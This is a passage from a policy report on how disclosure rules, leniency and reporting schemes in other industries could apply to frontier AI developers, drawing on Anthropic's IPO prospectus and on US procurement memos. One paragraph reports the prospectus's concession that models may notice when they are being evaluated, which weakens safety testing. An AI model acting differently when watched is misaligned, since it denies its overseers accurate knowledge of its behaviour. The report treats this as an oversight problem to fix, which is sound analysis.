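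The safety agency already published the same facts on its website, but the rule brought them to new readers by putting them in a document that fund managers read anyway. An executive had to sign that document, which probably made the record harder to ignore inside the company too. The effect was modest and came on top of an existing system of inspections and fines, so the study supports adding investor pressure to enforcement but gives no evidence that investors could replace it.

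### What Anthropic told its investors

AI developers now file with the same regulator. A company selling shares to the American public for the first time files a registration statement, Form S-1, containing a prospectus that describes its business, finances and risks. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft, and said it expected the news to leak (Bonifacic 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). Its prospectus, including the risk section, is not yet public, and SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* gives 2027 as the earliest date for a listing.

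Anthropic published its filing in October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse it or let it operate with too much autonomy. It also warns that AI could advance faster than the company can evaluate and safeguard new models.

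Some of the warnings in Anthropic's draft IPO prospectus are more informative. Wang and Soni (2026), who read the draft for Reuters, report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic conceded its models may notice when staff are evaluating them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It also said that it may discover some capabilities only after a released model has caused a serious incident. Anthropic told investors that automated safeguards could become outdated or that someone could switch them off by accident, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The filing also describes a September 2025 attack in which, Anthropic says, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its coding tool against roughly 30 targets and broke into a few.

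Anthropic is far more exact about money. It reports about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Wang and Soni found no figure in the draft for safety research spending. Anthropic had said elsewhere that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in one sample week in July. This is weak evidence because the firm chose the week and measured it itself, but it is at least a number that a rival could match.

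In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz found much of the prospectus to be repetitive boilerplate, with only brief mentions of existential risk. He thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and playing down the danger. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. The number of pages is therefore a poor measure of candour. The safety part of the prospectus lacks most of what made the toxic-release and mine-safety disclosures useful to outsiders.

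| | Toxics Release Inventory | Mine safety records | Safety risks in Anthropic's prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who records the facts | The plant | Inspectors for citations, the operator for injuries | Anthropic |
| Form | Pounds of each substance | Counts for each mine | Mostly prose |
| Can outsiders rank firms? | Yes, crudely | Yes | No |
| Can they see change from year to year? | Yes | Yes | Only in the wording |

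### Liability for misleading investors

A false statement in a prospectus can cost a company far more than a fine under an AI law. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable to buyers if the registration statement misstates a material fact or omits one needed to avoid misleading them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and damages can reach the full offering price of the shares. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public, so its theoretical maximum liability is about 81,300 times the top fine for one violation of California's SB 53.

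Its practical exposure is much smaller because Section 11 compensates buyers only for losses below the $83 offer price, and the first trade was at $111.50. After a scandal, the share price could fall by a quarter from that first trade without giving anyone a Section 11 claim. People who bought at the higher price could sue under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, but they would have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

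The same law rewards vagueness. Courts are less likely to find a forecast misleading if suitable warnings surround it. After a company's first offering, Congress also gives it a safe harbour, or protection from liability, for many forward-looking statements that come with meaningful cautions. An extra warning does a company little harm, because investors expect a long list, while a missing one could feature in a lawsuit. Lawyers have good reason to remove a statement that staff review 90% of the code a model writes, because it could turn out to be false, whereas "our safeguards may fail" hardly could.

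Saying nothing can be even safer. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, although a half-truth can. A developer that publishes a safety figure may therefore have to explain its context, which it can usually avoid by publishing none. This makes it riskier to be specific, which works against the unravelling that economists expect.

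The law does penalise one kind of boilerplate, a warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a suit against Alphabet, Google's parent, over risk warnings that did not mention a privacy flaw the company allegedly knew about. Rulings like this may be why Anthropic named the 2025 attack and, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, cited recent cybersecurity incidents, though the public already knew about both.

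### What shareholders would do with the facts

Better information would help only if shareholders wanted less risk and could make managers listen. Investors in a polluter care about releases that lead to fines, lawsuits or cleanup costs. The worst AI accidents could cost far more than the developer owns, but shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Anthropic said that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. In that case, no insurer would inspect the firm or charge it more for dangerous work. Mowshowitz points out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds perform identically. An investor choosing between them therefore has no financial reason to consider that outcome.

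Smaller incidents, by contrast, can lose the firm customers or bring regulation, and the stock market would still be working, so investors could punish the firm. These are the incidents investors have the most reason to ask about. But investors also want frequent releases, since Anthropic says that new models increase its customers' usage and therefore its revenue. If a safety test would delay a model by two months, a manager who skipped it might well be rewarded with a higher share price.

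Shareholders can't force changes at Anthropic by voting, because its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. The share price still matters to employees who own stock, and it will matter to the company if it has to raise more money for its computing commitments. On the first day of trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to make models safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* in Hindustan Times. If he keeps that promise, investors will find it hard to hurry Anthropic, but also to make it disclose more.

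A rule for AI developers modelled on the mining one could give investors more useful information than a longer list of risks. Every year, listed developers would fill in a standard table with the number of serious incidents, models released before testing was complete, and safeguards that failed. Like mine owners, they would have to report these figures whether or not they considered them material. That would matter for Alphabet or Meta, where even a serious AI incident may be small next to the company's profits. The rule would not apply to OpenAI until it went public. It would also need inspectors, as the mining rule does, because developers counting their own incidents would have the same reasons to undercount as factories reporting their toxic releases did.

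## Clinical trials: a journal's condition against an unused fine

Investors can punish a factory for its toxic releases only after it has reported them, but leading medical journals made disclosure by drug companies a condition of publication. In 2004 their editors announced that they would not publish a clinical trial, an experiment that tests a treatment on people, unless its sponsor (the company, university or agency in charge) had registered it in advance. Three years later Congress passed a law that requires sponsors to post their results and sets a fine for each day they are late.

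Both rules address selective publication. If a company runs five trials of a drug and publishes only the two that went well, the drug looks better than it is, and doctors can't take the other three into account because they don't know about them.

### Registration as the price of publication

The editors belonged to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, sponsors had to register a trial before enrolling its first patient if recruitment began on or after 1 July 2005. They had until 13 September to register older trials. The register had to belong to a non-profit organisation and be free for anyone to search online. According to *The ICMJE and URM*, a history of the committee's work, only ClinicalTrials.gov,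 run by the US National Library of Medicine, met the committee's criteria in 2004.

A sponsor that registers a trial names the treatment and the primary outcome (the main measure of success, such as deaths within a year). If it names the outcome before it has any data, it can't later switch to a more flattering one without leaving evidence of the change.

According to Bhatt's *Registration of clinical trials* (2008), drug companies resisted at first because they feared that registration would be burdensome and stifle competition, but the eventual response was overwhelming. In *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) found that the number of entries rose by 73% around the editors' deadline, from 13,153 on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October. Drug companies were under other pressure too, including a New York lawsuit against GlaxoSmithKline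 over unpublished antidepressant trials, but given the size and timing of the increase, the editors were probably mostly responsible for it.

The quality of the entries was less impressive. Zarin and colleagues checked whether sponsors had properly filled in the fields for the treatment's name and the primary outcome. In May, about 10% of company entries had a vague treatment name, all of them from four drug companies, and by October this had fallen to 2%. Of the 2,670 trials that companies registered between May and October, 24% had no primary outcome listed, and the other entries varied widely in how specific they were about it.

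The timing of the condition helps explain why so many companies accepted it. When a company registers a trial, it doesn't yet know whether the news will be good. Suppose that V is the value of publishing in a member journal and q is the chance that the company will want to. It then registers if

qV > K + D

where K and D are the preparation cost and the commercial loss from the compliance condition. With invented figures of $5,000 for the form, $100,000 for tipping off rivals and $2 million for a publication, a 6% chance of wanting to publish is enough. Once the trial fails, q may drop to zero and the editors lose their hold over the company, but by then the trial is on a public register.

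The condition was also easier to enforce than a fine. An editor only had to ask for a registration number, whereas an authority has to find a violation and prove it before imposing a fine.

### A law with daily fines

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) covers most trials of drugs and medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, except the earliest, small-scale ones. Sponsors must post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. A sponsor that misses the deadline can face a fine of up to $10,000 a day before adjustment for inflation, or $3.65 million for a year's delay.

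Nobody could say exactly which trials the law covered until the government issued a detailed rule in 2016. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre examined every trial they could identify whose results were due under the new rule by September 2019. They compared their findings with a 2015 study by Anderson and colleagues of trials that ended between 2008 and 2012. In April 2026 the FDA reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register.

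| Source | Trials | Posted results on time | Posted results at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, 2015 | 13,327 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito and colleagues, 2020 | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| FDA, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 70.4% |

The table exaggerates the improvement. Anderson and colleagues had to guess which trials the law covered, and their manual check suggested that 45% of the company trials in their sample didn't have to report. The FDA did not disclose which period it examined, as the law firm King & Spalding pointed out in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results*. DeVito and colleagues, who had the clearest definition, found that the on-time share had stopped rising by July 2018.

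Companies posted results on time for 50% of their trials, compared with 34% for other non-government sponsors, such as universities, and 31% for the US government, according to Fierce Biotech's report of the study. When DeVito and colleagues adjusted for differences such as sponsor size and type of trial, the gap between companies and other non-government sponsors widened, with companies' odds of reporting on time about three times as high.

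### Enforcement since 2007

DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no record that it had collected any. An FDA official had told them the year before that the agency's goal was voluntary compliance without legal action.

Since then the FDA has become somewhat more active. By April 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* by the lawyers Wicks and Clissold. In July 2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of notices and penalties showed no fine against any of the eight recipients, which include two doctors and several small biotech firms but none of the largest drug companies. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. In October it sent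 noncompliance letters to two more firms, Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026).

As with Connecticut's factories, something other than fines must explain why nearly two-thirds reported. The best clue is the sponsor's size, since the odds of reporting on time were almost twelve times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. A large drug company has staff for this work and needs the FDA's approval for its next product, so it has reason to stay on good terms with the agency. Universities were less prepared. In a 2018 survey of academic organisations, only 35% had a policy on reporting results (*Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*).

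Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, blamed companies that suppress unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, who write for an industry audience, think deliberate concealment is rare. In their experience, sponsors miss deadlines, lose the person responsible for reporting, or go out of business. Large sponsors' better reporting record supports this view. But DeVito and colleagues also found that once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. Concealment could explain this, but so could company closures, and nobody outside the firms can tell which without the missing results.

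### Problems with the comparison

The two success rates measure different things, because a 73% rise in registrations doesn't show what share of trials complied. A better guide is a 2009 *JAMA* study by Mathieu and colleagues, which examined 323 trials published in 2008 in 40 medical journals. According to the summary in NEJM Clinician, 28% of the trials were not registered at all, 14% were registered only after they ended, and another 12% were registered with the primary outcome missing or unclear. Fewer than half met the standard, which is close to the 41% that met the legal deadline for results. Some of these trials began before the editors' policy, and not all of the journals belonged to the committee, so the figure probably understates how well the policy worked. But all of these researchers wanted to publish, so the condition should have had the strongest effect on them.

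Editors didn't always enforce their own condition. *Surgical trials and trial registers* examined trials published in journals whose instructions to authors required registration. Of 86 trials that began recruiting in 2006 or later, 15 were not registered and 33 were registered only after they had started. An editor who wants to publish a strong paper has a reason to overlook a missing registration number, just as a regulator has reasons to overlook a violation.

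Registering a trial is also less of a burden than posting its results. Registering means filling in a short form about a plan. Posting results means preparing tables of outcomes and side effects, and it may reveal that a drug failed, so both K and D are larger for this task. Some of the journals' apparent advantage therefore comes from requiring the less burdensome task.

Journals also cannot compel disclosure of results that nobody wants to publish. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017. Researchers published articles on 69% of them but posted results on a government register for only 46%. The law didn't cover all of these trials, but the difference is what one would expect if academics prioritized articles, which help their careers, over posting results.

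Threatening to withhold a benefit can be as ineffective as threatening a fine. The 2007 law also requires federal agencies to withhold grant money from researchers who don't report. Yet *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that Anderson and DeVito both found lower compliance among trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or other government bodies than among industry trials. The grant could have given these researchers a reason to report, as publication does for authors, but a funder that wants the research done is reluctant to stop paying for it.

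### Filing and quality

Registration did not stop researchers from changing what they had promised to measure. Mathieu and colleagues found that 31% of the adequately registered trials had a discrepancy between the registered and published primary outcomes. They could assess its effect in 23 cases, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant result. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* covered only journals on the editors' committee, in the first two and a half years of the policy. Sponsors had made a substantive change to the primary outcome in 17% of the registry entries before publication.

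An editor can see at a glance whether a paper has a registration number, but has to compare the paper with its registry entry to learn whether the authors kept to their plan. In the compliance condition, p is therefore high for a missing entry and low for a misleading one.

Where sponsors obeyed the law, the results they posted on the register were generally of high quality and in many respects fuller than the journal articles, according to earlier research cited by DeVito and colleagues. This is probably in large part because library staff review each submission before accepting it. The review has limits, though. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one discrepancy between the two versions in 74% of the large late-stage trials they examined from prominent journals.

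These objections weaken the broad claim that conditions beat fines, but withholding something a firm wants is still a good way to get it to file a document, provided the gatekeeper actually withholds it. Withholding does much less to improve the document's quality, which depends on whether anyone checks it.

Even a poor entry has some value, because it shows that a trial exists. *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public website from the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, uses the register to name each overdue trial and its sponsor. The editors' condition thus made it easier to detect violations of the later law.

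### What governments ask when they buy AI

A gatekeeper for AI developers would have to control something the developers want and can't easily get elsewhere. Scientific journals can't fill this role because developers publish their reports on their own websites. The European Union offers lighter supervision to developers that sign its code of practice. The American government, as a large customer, can instead set the same terms for every seller.

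In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies what to request from companies selling large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Its memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), implements an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and agencies must ask each seller for at least four things:

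- a policy on acceptable uses
- a model, system or data card
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles

If the planned use calls for it, an agency can ask for more information, such as the instructions that steer the model's answers, the results of bias tests, and any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulations. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that someone would need to copy the model. They should make the requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so they can end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation.

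The memorandum covers safety only indirectly. Vought notes that cards often include identified risks and measures against them, but he doesn't require either. The adversarial testing he mentions is for bias. The memorandum has no questions about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or about how it behaves when it works alone. An agency may use the documents more broadly when it compares offers, but only if it says so in its call for bids. The memorandum also exempts national security systems, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

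Individual agencies can go further. The Department of Energy's contract clause, set out in a 2026 letter of the same title, requires sellers to document known risks and give advance notice of changes to safety policies that are likely to affect the outputs the government uses. On request, sellers must also describe the adversarial tests they ran before release and how they monitor the model afterwards. If a seller doesn't fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment and record the failure in the evaluations that agencies use when awarding later contracts. This comes much closer to a safety disclosure rule, but the seller does its own yearly check, and the clause doesn't apply to the management contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories.

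### Whether sellers comply

The public has almost no evidence on this. Neither the memorandum nor the Energy Department's clause requires anyone to publish the sellers' documents or a list of sellers that failed to provide them. Outsiders know that FDAAA works badly because it has both a public register and a public list of notices.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, doubts that the conditions have much force. The memorandum sets no minimum level of detail for the cards, so a seller can meet the requirement with generic answers. Agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most of the large developers already had contracts. Hickok's organisation had joined others in warning the budget office that Grok, xAI's model, was neither objective nor neutral, but the government kept expanding its use. xAI's card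 for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias". Hickok campaigns for stricter rules and wrote only two weeks after the deadline for agencies to update their policies, so it was early to judge. But the government's growing use of Grok resembles the conduct of the surgical journals, which kept publishing trials that broke their own rule.

The payments are also tiny. Hickok reports that xAI agreed to supply Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, and that OpenAI had a $1 contract due to run until August 2026. Withholding such sums would not punish the developers. They presumably accept these prices to get government staff used to their products and in the hope of larger contracts later. Exclusion could therefore still hurt them, and a bad mark that other agencies see probably matters more than the lost payment.

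The minimum conditions add little for a developer that already publishes system cards, because it can submit the same document. They could matter more for a company that releases a model without a card, as xAI did with Grok 4. The journals' condition was good at preventing this kind of failure.

A closer copy of the editors' rule would require developers to enter their planned safety tests on a public register before training a model, stating which dangerous capabilities they will test for, how, and what result would make them delay the release. Agencies would buy only models with an entry. Outsiders could then see when a developer had dropped a test or changed its threshold, and a firm could no longer avoid a bad result by quietly not testing for it. Someone would still have to compare the entries with the final reports, which many journals failed to do. The government would also have to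 be willing to go without a popular model. Editors can publish another paper instead, but an agency whose staff already rely on a chatbot may find it much harder to refuse the next version.

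## Lower penalties for firms that report themselves

Many agencies reduce or cancel the penalty for a firm that reports its own violation before they find it, a practice called leniency. A firm gains from this only if it would otherwise risk a penalty, so leniency still requires inspections and fines.

### A certain fine in place of a gamble

The standard theory comes from Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Suppose that a violation carries a fine of $10 million and the authority catches one violator in ten. A firm that keeps quiet then expects to pay $1 million on average. If the authority offers a certain fine of $950,000 to firms that come forward, a violator saves $50,000 by reporting itself. With s for the full fine, p for the chance of detection and r for the reduced fine, a firm reports if

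r ≤ ps

The offer hardly changes how many firms break the rule. A firm used to break it if it stood to gain more than $1 million, and that threshold is now $950,000, so only firms between the two figures behave differently.

The authority saves money because it doesn't have to inspect firms that have reported themselves. If 100 out of 1,000 firms have broken the rule and an inspection costs $50,000, inspecting a tenth of all firms costs $5 million. Once the 100 violators have reported themselves, inspecting a tenth of the other 900 costs $4.5 million. The authority has to keep doing those inspections, because violators report themselves only while they risk being caught if they don't.

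The discount also has to be very large. Halving the fine in this example would leave it at $5 million, five times what a silent firm expects to pay. Kaplow and Shavell thought reductions in practice were often too modest. They added that the discount should shrink as evidence against a suspect accumulates, because a smaller discount is enough to persuade someone who is about to be caught.

They also consider a version in which offences differ in seriousness. The reduced fine then rises with the harm, up to a maximum. The authority still inspects firms that report a minor offence, though less often than firms that report nothing, because otherwise a firm could confess to a minor offence to hide a serious one.

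### What the theory assumes

The most important assumption is that the firm already knows of its violation, but many firms have to search for violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, give the example of Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points at its Texas facilities for leaks and then interpret at least 4 million data points. If a search costs $200,000, a firm won't do it to save $50,000 on a fine. The search also produces records that a court can demand or an employee can leak, which raises the chance of discovery. AI developers face the same choice when they decide whether to test a model for a dangerous capability.

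In the basic model, every violator also has the same chance of detection. Feess and Walzl, in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, assume instead that offenders learn privately, after the offence, how likely the authority is to catch them. Suppose that half of the violators learn that their chance is 18% and the other half learn that it is 2%. The first group would expect to pay $1.8 million if it stayed silent, so it reports and pays the $950,000 fine. The second group expects to pay only $200,000 and stays silent. The average expected penalty falls from $1 million to $575,000, which weakens deterrence, and the authority still doesn't hear about the violations it is least likely to detect.

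Finally, the model leaves out everything a firm loses by reporting except the fine. With the other terms from the compliance condition, a firm reports if

K + D − B + r < p(F + S)

In the first worked example in this report, the left side came to $21 million before any fine for the violation itself, and the right side to $10.2 million. That firm would conceal the facts even if the authority waived that fine entirely, because it would still lose customers by disclosing them.

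### The Audit Policy

The EPA has run one of the best-documented leniency programmes for over thirty years. It grew out of complaints by firms that had investigated themselves, reported unlawful emissions to regulators and received large fines. There were several well-known cases, including that of the brewer Coors in Colorado. Some states then passed laws that kept the results of voluntary audits out of court or gave immunity to firms that reported and corrected violations. The EPA thought these laws went too far and issued its own, narrower Audit Policy in 1995, which it revised in 2000.

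The agency divides a fine into two parts. The economic benefit is the money the firm saved or earned by breaking the rule, and the gravity component is the punishment on top. EPA waives the whole gravity component if the firm meets nine conditions. The firm must

- discover the violation through an audit or a compliance management system
- discover it voluntarily, not through monitoring that the law requires
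- tell the agency in writing within 21 days
- do so before a regulator would probably have found the violation anyway
- correct it, in most cases within 60 days
- take steps to prevent a repeat
- have had no closely related violation at the same site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites in the past five
- not have caused serious actual harm, possibly created an imminent and substantial danger, or broken the terms of an order or settlement
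- cooperate with the agency

A firm that fails only the first condition still gets a 75% reduction. The agency also generally agrees not to recommend criminal prosecution of the firm, but it can still recommend prosecuting individuals. According to EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), the agency keeps the right to collect the economic benefit so that firms don't gain by complying late and undercutting competitors that obeyed the law.

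### Batteries and paperwork

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In EPA's own survey, 88% of firms that had used the policy said they would use it again, and the agency called the results very positive.

Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that firms had disclosed under the policy with those that the agency had found through ordinary enforcement. They coded the files of 137 cases under the policy between 1994 and 1999, which contained about 3,400 violations.

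| | Audit Policy | Ordinary cases decided by the agency | Ordinary cases in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of reporting and record-keeping rules | 92% | 18% | 4% |
| Failure to notify authorities of hazardous chemicals (the most common Audit Policy violation) | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Unauthorised discharges into water | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Average fine per violation, before any leniency | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

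The telephone company GTE accounted for many of the disclosures the agency publicised. It had committed 511 violations by not telling the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. A few very large cases like this one make up much of the data, but when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case, reporting failures still dominated.

Comparing the fines is useful because a missing report isn't always trivial. Firefighters, for example, need to know what chemicals are in a burning building. The agency proposed smaller fines for the self-reported violations, usually even among violations of the same law.

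Part of the explanation may lie in how the agency calculates the discount. Let x be the gravity component's share of the total fine F. A firm that meets all the conditions pays F(1 − x) if it reports and expects to pay pF if it doesn't, so it should report when

x > 1 − p

The size of the total fine does not affect whether reporting is worthwhile, so raising all fines in proportion would not lead firms to report more serious violations. In GTE's case the gravity component was $2.38 million, or 98% of the fine, so reporting was worthwhile if the chance of discovery was above 2%. For a factory that saved a lot of money by not replacing its filters, if half of its fine were economic benefit, reporting would be worthwhile only if the chance of discovery was above 50%. Pfaff and Sanchirico knew how the fine was divided in only eight cases, too few to test this explanation properly.

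Researchers have suggested several other reasons why firms might report paperwork failures rather than leaks. Paperwork failures may be cheaper to find. A firm that admits to an illegal discharge may also face a lawsuit from its neighbours, which the agency's leniency doesn't prevent. Some firms may report minor violations to keep inspectors away from major ones, although conversations with agency staff were inconclusive. Others may find and repair serious leaks without telling anyone, which would be good for the environment but would teach the authorities nothing about how often such leaks occur.

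The policy's exclusion of serious harm may matter less than one would expect. Between 1995 and 2020, nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures, and the agency refused leniency because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times, according to an agency document quoted by EHS Daily Advisor. The agency published the figure to correct misconceptions about the policy. But refusals could also be rare because firms with serious violations seldom reported them, and weak screening could have contributed. The agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that it lacked adequate controls for spotting criminal conduct and possible imminent hazards among the disclosures, National Law Review reports.

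### Inspections before and after a report

If leniency works as Kaplow and Shavell describe, firms should report more when they fear discovery. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the Audit Policy if they had recently experienced enforcement activity, such as an inspection. State laws that gave immunity for self-reported violations also made disclosure more likely. Other research on the policy, however, found no sign that inspections or enforcement actions increased its use. Still, nothing in this literature suggests that firms would report themselves in large numbers without any inspections.

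Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted enforcement resources away from these firms, and the improvement suggests that this shift was justified. Reduced scrutiny is also a commercial benefit, so it belongs in B along with any saving on the fine.

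Toffel and Short's results were less encouraging in an earlier version of the research, where they found strong evidence of improvement among facilities with clean records but none among those with a history of problems. A firm that chooses to report itself may already have capable managers, so the comparison can't prove that reporting caused the improvement. But it suggests that a regulator shouldn't reduce inspections of every firm that confesses. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, too, the authority keeps inspecting firms that confess to minor offences, and Pfaff and Sanchirico found that most offences confessed under the Audit Policy were minor.

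Later work by the two researchers also points to the importance of inspectors. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* summarizes the work as finding that close monitoring by regulators does more than the threat of sanctions to make firms keep their promises to police themselves. Short thought that activists could do some of the monitoring. Activists can watch a factory from outside more easily than they can monitor what happens on an AI developer's servers.

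### The race to confess

One American leniency programme does bring in serious offences, those of cartels, in which competing firms secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. The Justice Department had offered leniency since 1978, but officials decided each case at their discretion and received only about one application a year. In 1993 the department promised automatic immunity from criminal prosecution to the first firm that confessed before an investigation began, if it met certain conditions. The department also extended this protection to employees who cooperated. Firms that confess later can only negotiate a smaller penalty. According to department officials, applications rose to more than one a month after the change.

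The limit to one firm creates a race. Suppose that two firms fix prices and that each would pay a fine of $100 million on conviction. While both keep quiet, the chance of discovery is 10%, so silence costs each of them $10 million on average. If one confesses, the other is certain to pay. A firm that thinks there is a probability q that its partner will confess therefore expects silence to cost, in millions,

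100q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 90q

Suppose confessing would cost the firm $30 million in lost cartel profits and compensation to customers. The firm then does better to confess first if q exceeds 22%. Its partner can do the same calculation, so even mild distrust can break up the cartel. The authority has therefore raised the chance of discovery without hiring more investigators.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tried to measure the effect of the 1993 programme. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so he predicted how the number of discovered ones would change if the programme worked. Discoveries would rise soon after it began if it improved detection, and later fall below their old level if it also deterred firms from forming cartels, because there would be fewer to find. He found this pattern in two decades of American cases, and estimated that detection rose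 and cartel formation fell by roughly 60% each. The size of these estimates depends on his model, and penalties for cartels were also becoming harsher in those years, but the pattern is hard to explain if leniency had no effect.

The race works only if several parties are guilty of the same offence and each has evidence against the others. An AI developer whose model causes an accident usually has no accomplice. Its rivals don't have its logs, and they have no offence of their own to confess in exchange for immunity. A developer that stays silent needn't worry that another firm will confess first, so p is only as high as the authority's own investigators can make it.

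A developer's employees are the closest equivalent to the other members of a cartel, because they could report it first. Angelucci and Han analyse self-reporting inside a single firm, where an employee can report incriminating evidence before an accident happens. If a developer knew that any engineer who had seen an incident could report it and receive protection or a reward, it would have a reason to report first. That reason would be weaker than it is for cartel members, because most engineers haven't broken the law and face no penalty for staying silent. They may also own shares in the company, which would discourage them from reporting it.

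### Reports to an agency that cannot punish

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System separates reporting from punishment almost completely. Since 1976 pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers have reported mistakes and hazards to the space agency NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses these workers, may not use a report to discipline them unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it still records it but imposes no fine or licence suspension, provided that the person reported it within ten days, didn't act deliberately and had no recorded violation in the previous five years. The FAA first collected the reports itself, but aviation workers were wary of confessing to the agency that could ground them. NASA took over because it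 understood aviation and had no power to punish anyone. The system protects individuals, whose jobs may depend on a licence, but gives airlines no immunity for their own violations. It is designed to find hazards before they cause an accident, so it is unlikely to reveal what companies conceal afterwards.

### Confidential and tiered reports on AI

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which was partly written at Google DeepMind, applies several of these ideas to AI developers. It lists four reasons a developer might not report: rivals could exploit the information, the developer's reputation could suffer, it could become liable, and its competitors might not report in return. The paper also warns that a duty to disclose test results could discourage rigorous testing, the same problem that arose with environmental audits.

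They mainly propose sending different information to different recipients. Governments would receive everything, including details of training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information on risks, harms and safeguards. The incident reports they receive would describe the hazardous use of the model but leave out its architecture, training methods and data. This proposal reduces D in the compliance condition and goes a little further than Belfield's suggestion of splitting items between the public and the government, because competitors would learn about each other's accidents.

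A developer would receive other developers' reports only if it contributed its own. Early warning of a new kind of attack has commercial value, so firms would have a reason to join. They would have less reason to report their worst events, since they could qualify by contributing routine ones. Someone would have to judge whether each contribution was adequate.

Reports could hide the developer's name from rivals and experts. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers might still guess the developer from the tests a report describes. They often would, because there are so few frontier developers. Anonymity is easier to keep in aviation, where a report about a missed altitude could come from any of thousands of crews.

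Kolt and colleagues want governments to receive the names. The possible American recipients they list include the AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), which tests models and cannot fine anyone, and the Federal Trade Commission, which investigates companies and takes them to court. The FAA's experience suggests that developers would be more candid with the institute, but only if it could promise not to pass their reports to the commission.

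### Deposits and safe harbours

For a voluntary scheme, Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers make upfront payments and gradually get them back as they take part in good faith. They don't say how large the payments should be. A deposit of G raises the expected cost of concealment to

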